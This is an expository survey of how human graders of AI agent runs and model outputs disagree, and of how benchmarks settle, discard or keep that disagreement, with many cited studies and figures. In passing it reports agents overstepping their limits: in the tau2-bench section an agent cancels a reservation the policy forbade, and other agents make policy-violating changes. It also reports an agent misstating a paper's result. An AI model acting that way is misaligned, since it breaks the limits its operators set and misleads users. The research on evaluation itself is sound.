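Reruns would be most informative where graders disagree. For the pairs in *LongRCA Bench* that were more than 20 steps apart, a researcher could correct each of the two steps separately, rerun the agent several times from each, and compare the results with uncorrected reruns from the same points. If only one correction helped, that would favour the explanation of the grader who chose that step. If both helped, each grader would have found a real error, and the choice between them would depend on how the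 report defines the error to be found.

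## How disagreement is settled, discarded or kept

A published dataset usually has one label per item, even if the graders gave two or three different ones. Before publication, researchers screen the graders, combine their labels and often throw some items away. Each of these steps can raise the reported agreement, but only some improve the labels.

### Choosing the graders

For their study of school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate graders on four solutions each. Three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake in every test solution. Candidates had to find at least three of the four mistakes to pass, and only 21 did. The test kept out people who couldn't follow the mathematics, but it also favoured people who shared the researchers' idea of a major mistake. It couldn't show how anyone would grade an unclear solution, because the researchers had picked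 solutions they agreed on.

Uesato and colleagues had two people grade the same solutions for a fifth of the training problems, and removed anyone who agreed with the other grader less than 75% of the time. This excluded four of the 21 graders and 21% of the labelled data. The remaining graders agreed on the first wrong step in 92% of cases (κ = 0.915). The researchers acknowledge that this figure is slightly too high, because they measured it on the same solutions they had used to decide whom to remove. They expect the effect to be small, since graders fell into a group with high agreement and a group with low agreement. When they inspected the removed graders' disagreements, they mostly found mistakes, so removing those graders probably improved the labels.

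Agreement was lower for subtler errors. When graders judged whether solutions with correct final answers were sound throughout, raw agreement was 87% but κ was only 0.34. If both graders rejected solutions at the same rate, each rejected about 11% of them, and the second grader rejected about 41% of those the first rejected. The researchers' explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer often contains a clear mistake, while an error behind a right answer can be hard to judge. The training solutions came from problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so they probably contained more clear mistakes.

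Detailed instructions can also raise agreement while making the labels less meaningful. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on high agreement and achieved it, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. Similarly, graders could consistently apply a rule that every unstated assumption in a proof is an error, but they would reject many proofs that mathematicians accept.

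### Turning several labels into one

The simplest way to settle disagreement is by majority vote. This hides how close the vote was, so a step that two of three graders rejected looks the same in the published data as one that all three rejected.

Some researchers require unanimity instead. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to find the decisive error in an agent's run, did so in a pilot with 50 failed runs. A step counted as an error only if three graders each marked it and cited specific evidence. The pilot found 381 errors, with a κ of 0.538. The true number is probably higher. If each grader notices a real error 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three notice it only 51% of the time, while at least two notice it 90% of the time. Requiring unanimity is therefore a good way to collect undoubted errors, but not to estimate how common errors are.

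The same graders then labeled the outcomes of the 331 errors that had not been decisive. They judged that the agent repaired 205, that 104 persisted to the end, and that 22 stayed in the run but did no harm. Their κ was only 0.378. Qi and colleagues write that they kept a label only if all three graders agreed, yet all 331 errors have one. Unanimous agreement on every error would have given a κ of 1, so they must have settled some labels in another way.

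Discussion lets graders point out evidence that others have missed, but it also lets a confident grader persuade a hesitant one who was right. Both may have happened among the graders of factual consistency whose κ rose sharply after they talked. A record of who changed their label, and why, would show how much of that rise came from evidence that some graders had missed.

Having an expert settle disagreements is faster. Uesato and colleagues did this themselves for their validation set of 162 solutions. This made the labels consistent with the researchers' definition, but it doesn't show whether another expert would have ruled the same way. To check this, a second expert could rule separately on a sample of the disputes. If graders dispute 13% of solutions and two experts agree on 70% of those, about 4% of the final labels depend on which expert ruled. That is tolerable for ranking models,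 but it matters a great deal if only 5% of the solutions are flawed.

### Dropping disputed items

Dropping the items that graders dispute automatically raises the agreement figure. Qi and colleagues had three people find the decisive error in each of 110 failed coding runs. In 24 runs, no two people chose the same step. The researchers left these runs out of the published benchmark and report 66.7% pairwise agreement on the remaining 86.

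This figure must be the average over pairs of graders. It can't be the share of runs on which all three agreed, because no whole number of runs out of 86 gives 66.7%. Each run has three pairs of graders, and all three pairs match if the graders are unanimous, while only one matches if they split two to one. An average of 66.7% therefore means that half of the 86 runs were unanimous:

| Graders' choices | Runs | Matching pairs | All pairs | Agreement |
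|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the same step | 43 | 129 | 129 | 100% |
| Two chose the same step | 43 | 43 | 129 | 33.3% |
| **Runs kept** | **86** | **172** | **258** | **66.7%** |
| All three chose different steps | 24 | 0 | 72 | 0% |
| **All runs** | **110** | **172** | **330** | **52.1%** |

So two graders chose the same step in about 52% of the runs they were given, and the filter adds the other 15 percentage points. Correcting for chance does not remove the filter's effect. The reported κ for the 86 runs is 0.674, slightly higher than raw agreement. κ cannot exceed raw agreement, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

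The filter would produce respectable agreement even if graders chose steps at random. In a run of 120 steps, at least two of three such graders would pick the same step only about 2.5% of the time. But the filter would keep only those runs, and in each one at least one of the three pairs of graders would agree, so the published agreement would be at least 33%.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, majority voting gave a usable label for the decisive step in 86 out of 110 runs, or 78%, and the other 24 were lost. This loss is easy to miss because the main text says that voting gave usable labels for 91.9% of the coding runs. According to the appendix, that figure is for a different label, the kind of information the error contradicted, such as the task's instructions or an earlier observation. Usable labels are also easy to get when there are few categories, because three people choosing at random among three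 categories would produce a majority 78% of the time.

Dropping disputed runs is reasonable in a benchmark that compares automatic methods, since there is no majority label to score them against, but it is a bigger problem for research on why agents fail. Qi and colleagues report that 57.1% of the decisive errors in coding runs were errors of reasoning, but this figure covers only runs in which graders could agree on the decisive step. If failures with several interacting causes are harder to locate, they will be underrepresented. *ProcessBench* faced the same problem when it discarded about 30% of its solutions.

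By contrast, removing unreliable graders, as Uesato and colleagues did, need not make the remaining data easier, because those graders could have labelled both easy and hard solutions. In both cases, publishing agreement before and after the removal, along with the number of items lost, would help.

### Drafts written by a language model

Graders who work separately but start from the same draft can reach agreement that they would not have reached without it. People tend to stay close to a suggestion they have seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

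In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 draft labels with supporting evidence for their failed coding runs. Two people then separately reviewed each run and finalised the labels. Their κ ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label, and was 0.83 for the root cause. Their weighted κ was at least 0.94 for the decisive error, the point of no recovery and the first visible sign of trouble. They discussed the remaining disagreements afterwards.

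These figures are far above the 40% agreement on the step in *LongRCA Bench*, where students had no suggested cause. Anchoring is one possible reason. Suppose two people working alone would choose the same step as each other in 40% of runs, and each would choose the same step as the draft in 40% of runs. They would agree 55% of the time if each accepted the draft without forming an opinion in half of the runs, and 89% of the time if each did so in 90% of the runs.

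But the drafts may have been good, and there are other differences. Half of the failed runs in *Failure as a Process* had 27 steps or fewer, and weighted κ gives credit for near misses. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often people changed the drafts, and a low rate could mean either that the drafts were good or that graders hadn't checked them. A better test would be to plant wrong drafts in a sample of runs and count how many the graders correct.

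The graders in *TRAJDEBUG* saw three drafts per run, from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Qi and colleagues checked for anchoring by comparing each draft with the final label. The models' drafts matched the final label in 31.4% to 55.8% of the coding runs and 53.2% to 76.8% of 400 customer-service runs. The researchers note that no single model consistently determined the labels. This makes it unlikely that the graders copied one model throughout, but they could still have picked one of the three drafts for each run.

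GPT-5.4's results show why this check can't determine whether the drafts influenced the graders. The model's drafts matched 55.8% of the final labels for the coding runs, but when the researchers later tested it as an automatic method, it matched only 10.5%. It had the correct specification and the details of the failed tests when it wrote the drafts, but had neither in the later test. The extra information may explain the whole difference, or the graders may have followed the drafts. Withholding the drafts from graders for a random half of the runs would distinguish between these explanations.

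### Graders who see the machine's verdict

Rosset and colleagues measured a machine's influence on human graders more directly. Two people first judged a web agent's run on their own. They then saw the verdict and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, the automatic judge under test, and said whether they agreed. Agreement between the verifier and the people's combined outcome label rose from κ = 0.39 to κ = 0.63. People changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure.

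The effect on the two people's agreement with each other is less clear. They disagreed about fewer runs after seeing the verdict, but their κ fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The paper reports 22 disagreements before and 18 after among all 106 runs, and 21 before and 18 after among the 103 runs with exactly two graders. The 215 total gradings leave three graders for each of the other three runs. Both sets of counts can be right if the graders of one of those three runs disagreed at first.

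The published percentages and kappas for the 103 runs imply roughly these counts:

| | Before seeing the verdict | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both say success | About 29 | About 16 |
| They disagree | 21 | 18 |
| Both say failure | About 53 | About 69 |
| Raw agreement | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 53% | 63% |
| κ | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on "success" | About 73% | About 64% |

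Most of the changes were from success to failure, which made "failure" the more common label by a wider margin and raised the agreement expected by chance. Expected agreement rose by ten percentage points and raw agreement by only three, so κ fell. The graders also agreed less about which runs had succeeded, since the number of runs both approved fell by nearly half while the number of disputes hardly changed. With only 103 runs, the drop in κ could easily be luck. People also changed 25 process labels, but the number of disagreements about process stayed at 28.

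Some of the changes were clearly corrections. One grader had approved a run in which the agent found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In another run, the agent listed services at a UPS pickup point. The grader had accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services, then rechecked the screenshots and found none of the services there. In cases like these, the machine's output led the grader to evidence that anyone can check.

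The second set of labels may therefore be more accurate, but it is a poor test of the judge that influenced it. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes in this dataset, their evidence is a κ of 0.58, calculated from the labels people gave after seeing the judge's verdict. Against the labels people gave beforehand, the judge's κ was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between the two people. The judge's raw agreement with people was 79%, about the same as theirs with each other, but it rejected 62% of the runs that people had approved.

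The comparison with two older judges also used the later labels, which favored the only judge whose reasoning the graders had read. It would be fairer to show graders the reasoning of all three judges without naming the judges, or to have new graders settle the disputed runs from the evidence alone.

### The case for keeping disagreement

All of these methods are meant to produce one correct label, but some researchers think that agents' failures often don't have one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, which keeps the disagreement. The researchers interviewed candidates, tested them on sample runs and hired three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI. The experts independently reviewed 289 runs by teams of agents. They could flag any number of steps as causing the failure, and for each one they explained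 what was wrong and what the agent should have done. They weren't shown a model's draft or told which strategy to prefer.

Of the steps flagged by at least one expert, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. When one expert flagged a step, a given colleague had also flagged it about 48% of the time. The researchers also report that pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. This figure appears to exclude steps that nobody flagged, because the shares above imply an average disagreement of 56% among flagged steps. If the experts had together flagged a tenth of all steps, two experts would still have agreed on about 94% of all steps on average.

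The argument for keeping these differences is that the cause of a failure depends on what the agents should have done instead. Suppose a team of agents could have answered a question by searching the web or by writing code. An expert who thinks they should have searched first will blame the step where they started coding, while one who finds coding acceptable will blame a later mistake in the code. Both experts have read the log correctly, and a majority vote would discard a useful diagnosis.

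MP-Bench therefore ranks steps by the share of experts who flagged them, so a developer can start with the steps that all three flagged. The benchmark scores an automatic method by how closely its ranking matches the experts', giving the most weight to the top of the list. On the longer runs, the best model scored 0.44 out of 1 on the strictest version of this measure, compared with 0.13 for random guessing.

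In and colleagues infer that language models did badly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because the models lacked ability. That is probably part of the reason, since a model that names a step only a minority of experts would choose gets no credit under a single label, but it can't be the whole reason. In the customer-service runs from *TRAJDEBUG*, pairs of graders chose the same step 91.2% of the time, while the best model given only a prompt and the failed run found that step in 52.5% of the runs. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the graders had seen the models' drafts and knew which requirements the agent had failed to meet, but a shortage of acceptable answers doesn't explain a gap that large.

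Keeping every label also keeps every mistake. Kraus and Kroll make this objection to researchers who treat all responses as equally valid, because people get tired, misread instructions and click the wrong button in any task. They suggest deciding how to treat disagreement according to the kind of question:

- Some questions have an observable answer, such as how often a name appears in a document. Disagreement means that someone made an error.
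- Other questions have clear guidelines but leave room for judgement, such as what an ambiguous image shows. Some disagreement is reasonable.
- A third kind depends on people's own values and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. Researchers should expect disagreement and record it.

Grading an agent's run involves questions of both fact and judgement. Graders can check the record to see whether the agent opened the booking details, but they have to judge whether it should have. A label such as "step 6 caused the failure" combines fact and judgement, so a benchmark can't treat disagreement about it as entirely error or entirely opinion.

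MP-Bench's ranking has the same problem. All steps that only one expert flagged have the same rank, whether that expert noticed something the others missed or misread the log. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in strictness, because an expert who flags many steps will often flag steps that no one else does. The benchmark also loses some detail when a language model merges the experts' reasons for each step into one summary. The summary is supposed to cover every view, but two experts who flagged a step for incompatible reasons still count as agreeing about it.

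Where disagreement is worth keeping, researchers can use the share of graders who gave each verdict as the label. If two of three graders reject a step, its label can be 0.67 instead of "wrong". Researchers can then compare a model's stated probability with that label using a scoring rule such as cross-entropy, which penalises misplaced confidence. A model that gives a 67% chance of an error gets a penalty of 0.64, and one that gives 99% gets 1.54. With only three graders, though, the share is a rough estimate. Kraus and Kroll asked people whether each of 50 questions called for a subjective answer, with an average of 16 people judging each question. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's α was 0.21), but the average ratings still showed that people considered most of the questions subjective, which was enough to choose between two content filters.

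### Separating mistakes from differences in judgement

Written reasons are the most useful evidence, because someone can check them against the log. If a grader blames step 5 for ignoring a warning that first appeared at step 9, the label is wrong. If both graders' reasons are accurate, they probably have different standards, and the instructions should either specify one or allow both. Qi and colleagues rejected vague reasons such as "the agent seems off-track". Requiring specific evidence makes labels easier to check, but it could also discourage graders from reporting omissions, because a step the agent skipped leaves no line in the log to quote.

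The reason for a disagreement can also reveal a fault in the grading scheme. Uesato and colleagues show a solution about counting fish that they considered correct, but in which a grader marked an error at a blank line just before the final answer. The simplest remedy is to delete blank lines before grading, rather than keep the label as a second perspective or blame the grader's mathematics.

When the reasons for a disagreement are unclear, the same person can regrade the steps. If an expert who alone flagged 40 steps flags only 15 of them again, most of the original flags were probably lapses or close calls. If the expert flags 36 again, those flags reflect a stable opinion. That opinion can still be wrong, for instance if the expert misunderstands how a tool works, so someone should still check the reasons for those 36. Questions with known answers can identify inattentive graders with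 less work. Kraus and Kroll gave each participant one such question and excluded the six out of 86 who failed it.

Correcting a disputed step and rerunning the agent can test whether that step caused the failure, but only if the correction is specific to that step. Qi and colleagues gave agents written feedback on their failures and had them start the tasks again. The agent had failed 28 of 100 coding tasks. It solved nine of the 28 after feedback from their method, eight after feedback from a simple prompt, and six after general reflection on the run. The study did not include a second attempt without feedback for comparison, and differences this small can't show which diagnosis was correct.

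These checks are too slow to run on every disputed label, but researchers can check a random sample. A sample of 50 disputes would be enough to estimate the share that are mistakes to within about 14 percentage points. The researchers should correct the labels or get more graders if most of the disputes are mistakes. If most are differences in judgement, a majority vote would only record which standard was more common among the graders they hired.

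## Turning judgements into checkable assertions

When graders disagree because they have different standards, someone can write the standard down as an assertion and test whether other people can apply it. An assertion is a single statement about an output that is either true or false and specifies the evidence that decides it. "Step 2 is adequately justified" doesn't qualify, because people can disagree about what is adequate. "The solution gives a reason that rules out unequal sides" is much closer, but it needs more work before two strangers would apply it the same way.

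### Writing an assertion from a disagreement

The procedure starts from ordinary grading:

1. Have two people grade the same outputs without conferring.
2. For each disagreement, ask both for a written reason that points to something in the output or something missing from it.
3. Find the unstated criterion by asking each grader what change to the output would reverse their verdict.
4. Write that criterion as one true-or-false statement, with the evidence that decides it and the conditions under which it applies.
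5. Have two people, preferably new ones, apply it to new outputs without conferring.
6. Measure their agreement on that assertion by itself.
7. Keep the assertion, rewrite it and test it again, or drop it.

Graders A and B disagreed about step 2 of the rectangle solution, which claims by symmetry that the area is largest at x = y. B rejected the step but would accept it if the solution added that the area equals 25 − (x − 5)². A accepted the step and would reject it only if the claim were false. They agree about the mathematics, but A is grading whether the step is true and B is grading whether the solution shows that it is.

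These are two separate assertions. Both graders would mark "the area is largest when the sides are equal" as true. The other assertion is the one about ruling out unequal sides, and A might still argue that "by symmetry" is a reason. A fuller version prevents this:

- Statement: the solution gives a reason why no rectangle with perimeter 20 and unequal sides has an area of 25 or more.
- Evidence: a line that the grader copies from the solution.
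- Not enough: an appeal to symmetry alone, or a few examples such as 4 × 6 = 24.
- Condition: the task asks for a justified answer, not just a number.

Suppose two new graders apply this assertion to 40 other solutions. Both mark it true for 22 and false for 10, and they disagree on eight, four in each direction. Raw agreement is 80% and κ is 0.56. Six of the eight disputed solutions cite the theorem that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. One grader thinks citing a known theorem is a reason, and the other thinks it only restates the conclusion. The team decides that a standard theorem counts if the solution names it, adds this rule to the assertion and tries it on 40 more solutions. The graders disagree on only three of these, and κ is 0.83.

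That improvement could still be luck. With 40 solutions per round, the 95% intervals overlap, running from about 0.29 to 0.83 and from 0.65 to 1. The disappearance of disputes about theorems is more informative. If the remaining disputes had no common cause, another rewrite would probably not help, and the team would have to either drop the assertion or report it as a matter of opinion. If they dropped it, the test would no longer cover justification and would miss the problem grader B complained about.

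Each assertion should have its own agreement figure. If graders agree on a contested assertion 60% of the time and always agree on three trivial ones, such as "the solution states an answer", their pooled agreement is 90%.

New graders test an assertion better than the people who wrote it, because the writers may have settled borderline cases in conversation without writing down what they decided. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators gave the same label to 62% of items. When a newcomer joined two of them for the next round, the figure fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. Graders' agreement on an assertion about a model's answer can depend on shared habits in the same way, although the items in this study were not AI outputs.

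### From proof checkers to yes/no criteria

Assertions differ in how much they leave for a person to decide. The examples below use the rectangle and the agent that had to book a refundable room in Lyon:

| Kind of assertion | Example | What decides it | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | For every real number x, x(10 − x) ≤ 25 | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
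| End state | The hotel's records contain a refundable booking for 12 June | A database query | Whether this covers everything the user wanted |
| Rule on recorded actions | The agent opened the booking details before it paid | A search of the log | Whether the rule suits the task |
| Single factual claim | The confirmation page gives the date as 12 June | A comparison with the page | Which source counts and how closely it must match |
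| Yes/no rubric criterion | The agent clearly warned the user that the room was non-refundable | A reader | What "clearly" requires |

Formal proof removes nearly all disagreement about steps. Someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim they wanted to prove. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, except for the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. A formal statement that omitted this exception would be false. One that accidentally excluded every zero would be true but worthless, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than reading the proof, but it takes the same kind of judgement as deciding what a question means, which graders also have to do.

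Checking factual claims one at a time can expose errors that a reader would easily miss. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement in a model's image-captioning score, although the research paper's abstract, which the agent had opened, gave the figure as 2.8%. Someone must first separate such claims from the surrounding text, and people can do this fairly consistently. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), annotators reached 92% agreement when they divided speech from health videos into single claims.

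Many criteria in existing rubrics need a reader to judge them. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) divided rubrics for summaries, medical conversations and dialogue into 75 smaller criteria. They asked a language model to match each criterion to any of four simple programs, which checked for things like repeated phrases or a cut-off ending. The model found no match for any of the criteria. A larger set of programs might have covered some of them, but no simple text check can decide whether a summary is coherent.

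### A rule on database changes

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared a rule applied to agents' recorded actions with the judgements of people and of automatic judges. The study used tau2-bench, in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agents can change the company's database, but a written policy limits which changes they may make. Two models attempted 90 tasks repeatedly, producing 2,160 runs. In one run, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow customers to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway and ended the conversation politely.

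Under Im's rule, a run fails if its log records a database change when the task doesn't call for one, or records no change when the task does. Applying the rule takes no judgement, but someone first has to decide whether each task calls for a change.

Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 of the runs. They saw the policy, the conversation and the agent's changes to the database, but not the expected result or any automatic verdict. They answered three questions about each run:

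| Question | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Was its decision to change or not change the database right? | 75.0% | 0.48 |

Asking only about success would have hidden the problem with the policy. The two people met afterwards and resolved their disagreements, and Im compared the automatic methods with the resulting labels.

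Of the 120 runs, 11 contained a forbidden change that people had judged to be wrong. The rule caught all 11. A language-model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11 when it read a shortened record of the run and 10 when it read the whole record. Giving it the policy did not help, as it then passed all 11 with either record.

Im's definition of a forbidden change guaranteed the rule's perfect score. Im counted a change as forbidden if people judged the agent's decision wrong and the task did not call for a change, and the rule checks for exactly that mismatch. A fairer test covers all 53 runs in which people judged the decision about the database to be wrong. The rule flagged 24 of these, along with six of the 67 runs in which people judged the decision right. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Comparing the whole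 final database with the expected one caught 40 of the 53.

The judges' failures do not depend on how Im defined a forbidden change. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed six of the 11. When its instructions included the policy, it passed none, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that people considered correct on all three questions, while the rule rejected two. A crude assertion that is nearly always right about one kind of failure can therefore usefully supplement a judge that reads the whole conversation.

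Checking the end state can also miss policy violations. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the same airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the agents' changes violated the policy even though the database ended up in the expected state. For example, an agent might grant a refund without checking that the customer qualifies, when the customer happens to qualify.

Graders also can't check an assertion if they can't see the evidence it refers to. In some runs, Im had a language model check each proposed change before the agent made it. The model rejected one legitimate change to an order five times, repeatedly giving the reason that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a database record, but the program had passed on only the first 800 characters. Im later found a similar cut in the material prepared for the human graders and fixed it before they started.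 Graders need the option to answer "can't tell", so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for a failure by the agent.

### Agreement between people on yes/no criteria

The best test of whether assertions help people agree would be to give the same outputs to two groups of graders, one judging each output as a whole and the other judging it assertion by assertion. Most available figures come from studies that used only one of these formats. They measure how well people agree on assertions, but not how much of that agreement comes from splitting the judgement up.

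The largest example is HealthBench, released by Arora and colleagues in 2025, in which physicians decided whether AI answers in medical conversations met particular criteria, one at a time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes/no decisions by 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. On average, two physicians agreed 78% of the time, but they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance because 77% of all labels were "met". That gives a κ of roughly 0.38, so a yes/no format does not guarantee agreement.

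Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between the 34 criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in whether an answer passed, but at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Most disagreement was specific to the case. Rewriting the criteria could still reduce disagreement. If all 34 are vague to a similar degree, differences between them will explain little of the disagreement, even if sharper wording would help with every one.

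Missing information is a more promising target. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase as when it had no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, but find it harder to agree when they have to guess what the patient meant. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

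Other studies report anything from poor to nearly perfect agreement:

- Legal experts agree almost perfectly on yes/no criteria, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers. The review also warns that coarse labels discard information.
- In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), people marked items on a checklist for each AI response as pass, fail or not applicable. Their κ was 0.62.
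- Two people graded AI answers to a series of questions about brain scans in *BrainTRACE* (2026). Their weighted κ was between 0.65 and 0.94 for the first five steps, but only 0.31 for the last, which combined the earlier findings into a conclusion. With 60 answers spread over six steps, each of these figures is very uncertain.

If the pattern in *BrainTRACE* is real, it suggests a limit to splitting judgements into separate assertions. Graders can check separately whether a lesion has grown and whether the patient has a fever, but someone still has to judge whether the diagnosis follows from both. A list of assertions omits that judgement unless one of them covers it.

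Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) designed *PaperBench* to avoid such gaps. It tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide each task into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 pass/fail criteria. At every level, meeting all the smaller requirements had to guarantee that the agent had met the larger one. This is a good rule for any set of assertions, but it is slow to follow, since each rubric took several weeks. *PaperBench* compares automatic judges with human labels, so it doesn't show whether two experts would have applied the criteria in the same way.

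### Ticking boxes on a mathematics exam

Mathematics teachers have graded step-by-step solutions using something close to assertions. In *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, a study by Moons and Vandervieren with the Flemish government's exam commission, ten assessors graded the same 30 handwritten exams by ticking prepared statements, such as "curly bracket is missing". Each statement added or subtracted points, and some became available only after the assessor had ticked another. Agreement between the assessors (κ) was 0.71 for the whole exam and ranged from 0.47 to 0.86 for individual questions.

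Nobody graded the same exams in the ordinary way, so 0.71 isn't evidence that the boxes helped. Moons and Vandervieren instead tested whether it mattered if assessors could see the points attached to each box. It made no clear difference overall, with a κ of 0.72 when the points were hidden and 0.70 when they were visible, but it did for some questions. In one question, the box for a missing curly bracket took off a third of the marks, and assessors who could see this ticked it much less often. κ for that question was 0.91 with hidden points and 0.76 with visible ones.

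The assessors who could see the points were probably adjusting their answers to reach a mark they considered fair. Graders of AI outputs may do the same if they know that one "no" will fail a solution they like. But hiding the points does not always improve agreement. On a question with complicated instructions, κ was 0.87 with visible points and 0.72 with hidden ones. Moons and Vandervieren think assessors used the points to check that similar answers got similar marks.

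### Agreement between people and automatic judges

Developers often use checklists to make automatic judges more reliable rather than to help people agree. CheckEval, for example, breaks broad qualities into smaller questions, which it then filters, as *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists did not always improve automatic evaluation, so they do not reliably bring judges' ratings closer to people's.

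Splitting a rubric into separate criteria can even make automatic grading worse. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of instructing a model to grade open-ended work in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, using four collections with expert grades. Giving the model a single rubric reduced its average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with existing automatic graders. Splitting the rubric consistently did worse than simpler methods, possibly because a model grading one criterion at a time misses how the criteria fit together.

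Explicit criteria also leave room for differences in strictness. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a physiology answer had to identify the hormone motilin and mention a particular pattern of muscle contractions. The criterion was unambiguous, but judges deducted different amounts from an answer that named the hormone and omitted the pattern. Limiting each judge to "mentioned" or "not mentioned" would have left no partial credit to adjust.

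Some figures for people and machines are much higher than others:

| Study | People with each other | People with automatic judges |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, from Borgohain and Mariathas | 78%, κ about 0.38 | F1 = 0.71 |
| *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* | κ = 0.62 | κ = 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Starace and colleagues | — | F1 = 0.83 |
| Moons and Vandervieren, student exams | κ = 0.71 | — |

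F1 scores and kappas are on different scales, so figures are comparable only within a row, and only if they use the same measure. Compared this way, the checklist judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), automatic judges matched the human labels on 95% to 97% of 732 rubric items. The judges had the same evidence from the agents' working environment, which may have made many items easy to verify. The human labels were set after people had resolved their disagreements, so we can't tell from them how well people agreed at first.

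### Criteria that distort the score

Two graders can agree perfectly about whether a reply contains a web link, even if nobody asked for one. Rosset and colleagues found several faults of this kind in rubrics that a language model had written. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and then look up songs by its performers on Spotify. The rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs:

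| Criterion | Original rubric | Improved rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Event details | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket information | 0/1 | — |
| Link to the event | 0/1 | — |
| List of performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Search on Spotify | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Choice of songs | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Links to the songs | 0/1 | — |
| **Total** | **5/9 (56%)** | **5/6 (83%)** |

The agent did the same work and earned five points under both rubrics. Rosset and colleagues require a score of at least 80% to pass, so the agent failed under the original rubric and passed under the improved one.

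Some of the improvement in their examples has causes other than deleting such items. For a task about a hotel in Jakarta, the score rose from 2/8 to 9/9. The original rubric had two unrequested items worth four points, and deleting them would have raised the score only to 2/4. The rest of the rise came mainly from accepting the agent's choice of hotel, which the original grading had rejected. A higher score is therefore not evidence of a better rubric, and someone has to compare both versions with human labels.

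Rubric writers may add unrequested criteria because their instructions invite them to. A prompt that *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adapts from Cook and colleagues allows a checklist to include "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain". People also disagree about what is sensible. When graders wrote their own rubrics for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, two graders' rubrics differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average, and the scores for one case ranged from 0% to 100%. Rubric writers can check each criterion by quoting the words in the task that make it necessary. Some criteria are justified without an exact quotation. For example, a request for a proof implies that the proof should be valid.

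Another fault in a rubric is penalizing one mistake twice. Rosset and colleagues asked an agent to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the one with the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. If one criterion is choosing the right person and another is reporting that person's net worth, the agent loses points on both. They suggest replacing the second criterion with whether the agent reported the net worth of the person it had identified. The outcome label already records that the final answer is wrong.

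Dependent criteria distort agreement as well, because a single disagreement about the surname can count several times.

Some criteria should count only under certain conditions. One task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or for a statement that there were no flights. The agent got all nine points for searching and for checking whether flights existed, but only one of four for the price, so it scored 10/13. If there had been no flights, a rubric that still counted the price would have given a perfect performance 9/13, or 69%. Leaving out the price criterion would have given 9/9. The condition is an assertion too, so graders should record separately whether it held. Otherwise, if one grader marks the price criterion "no" and another marks it "not applicable", it is unclear whether they disagree about the flights or about the price.

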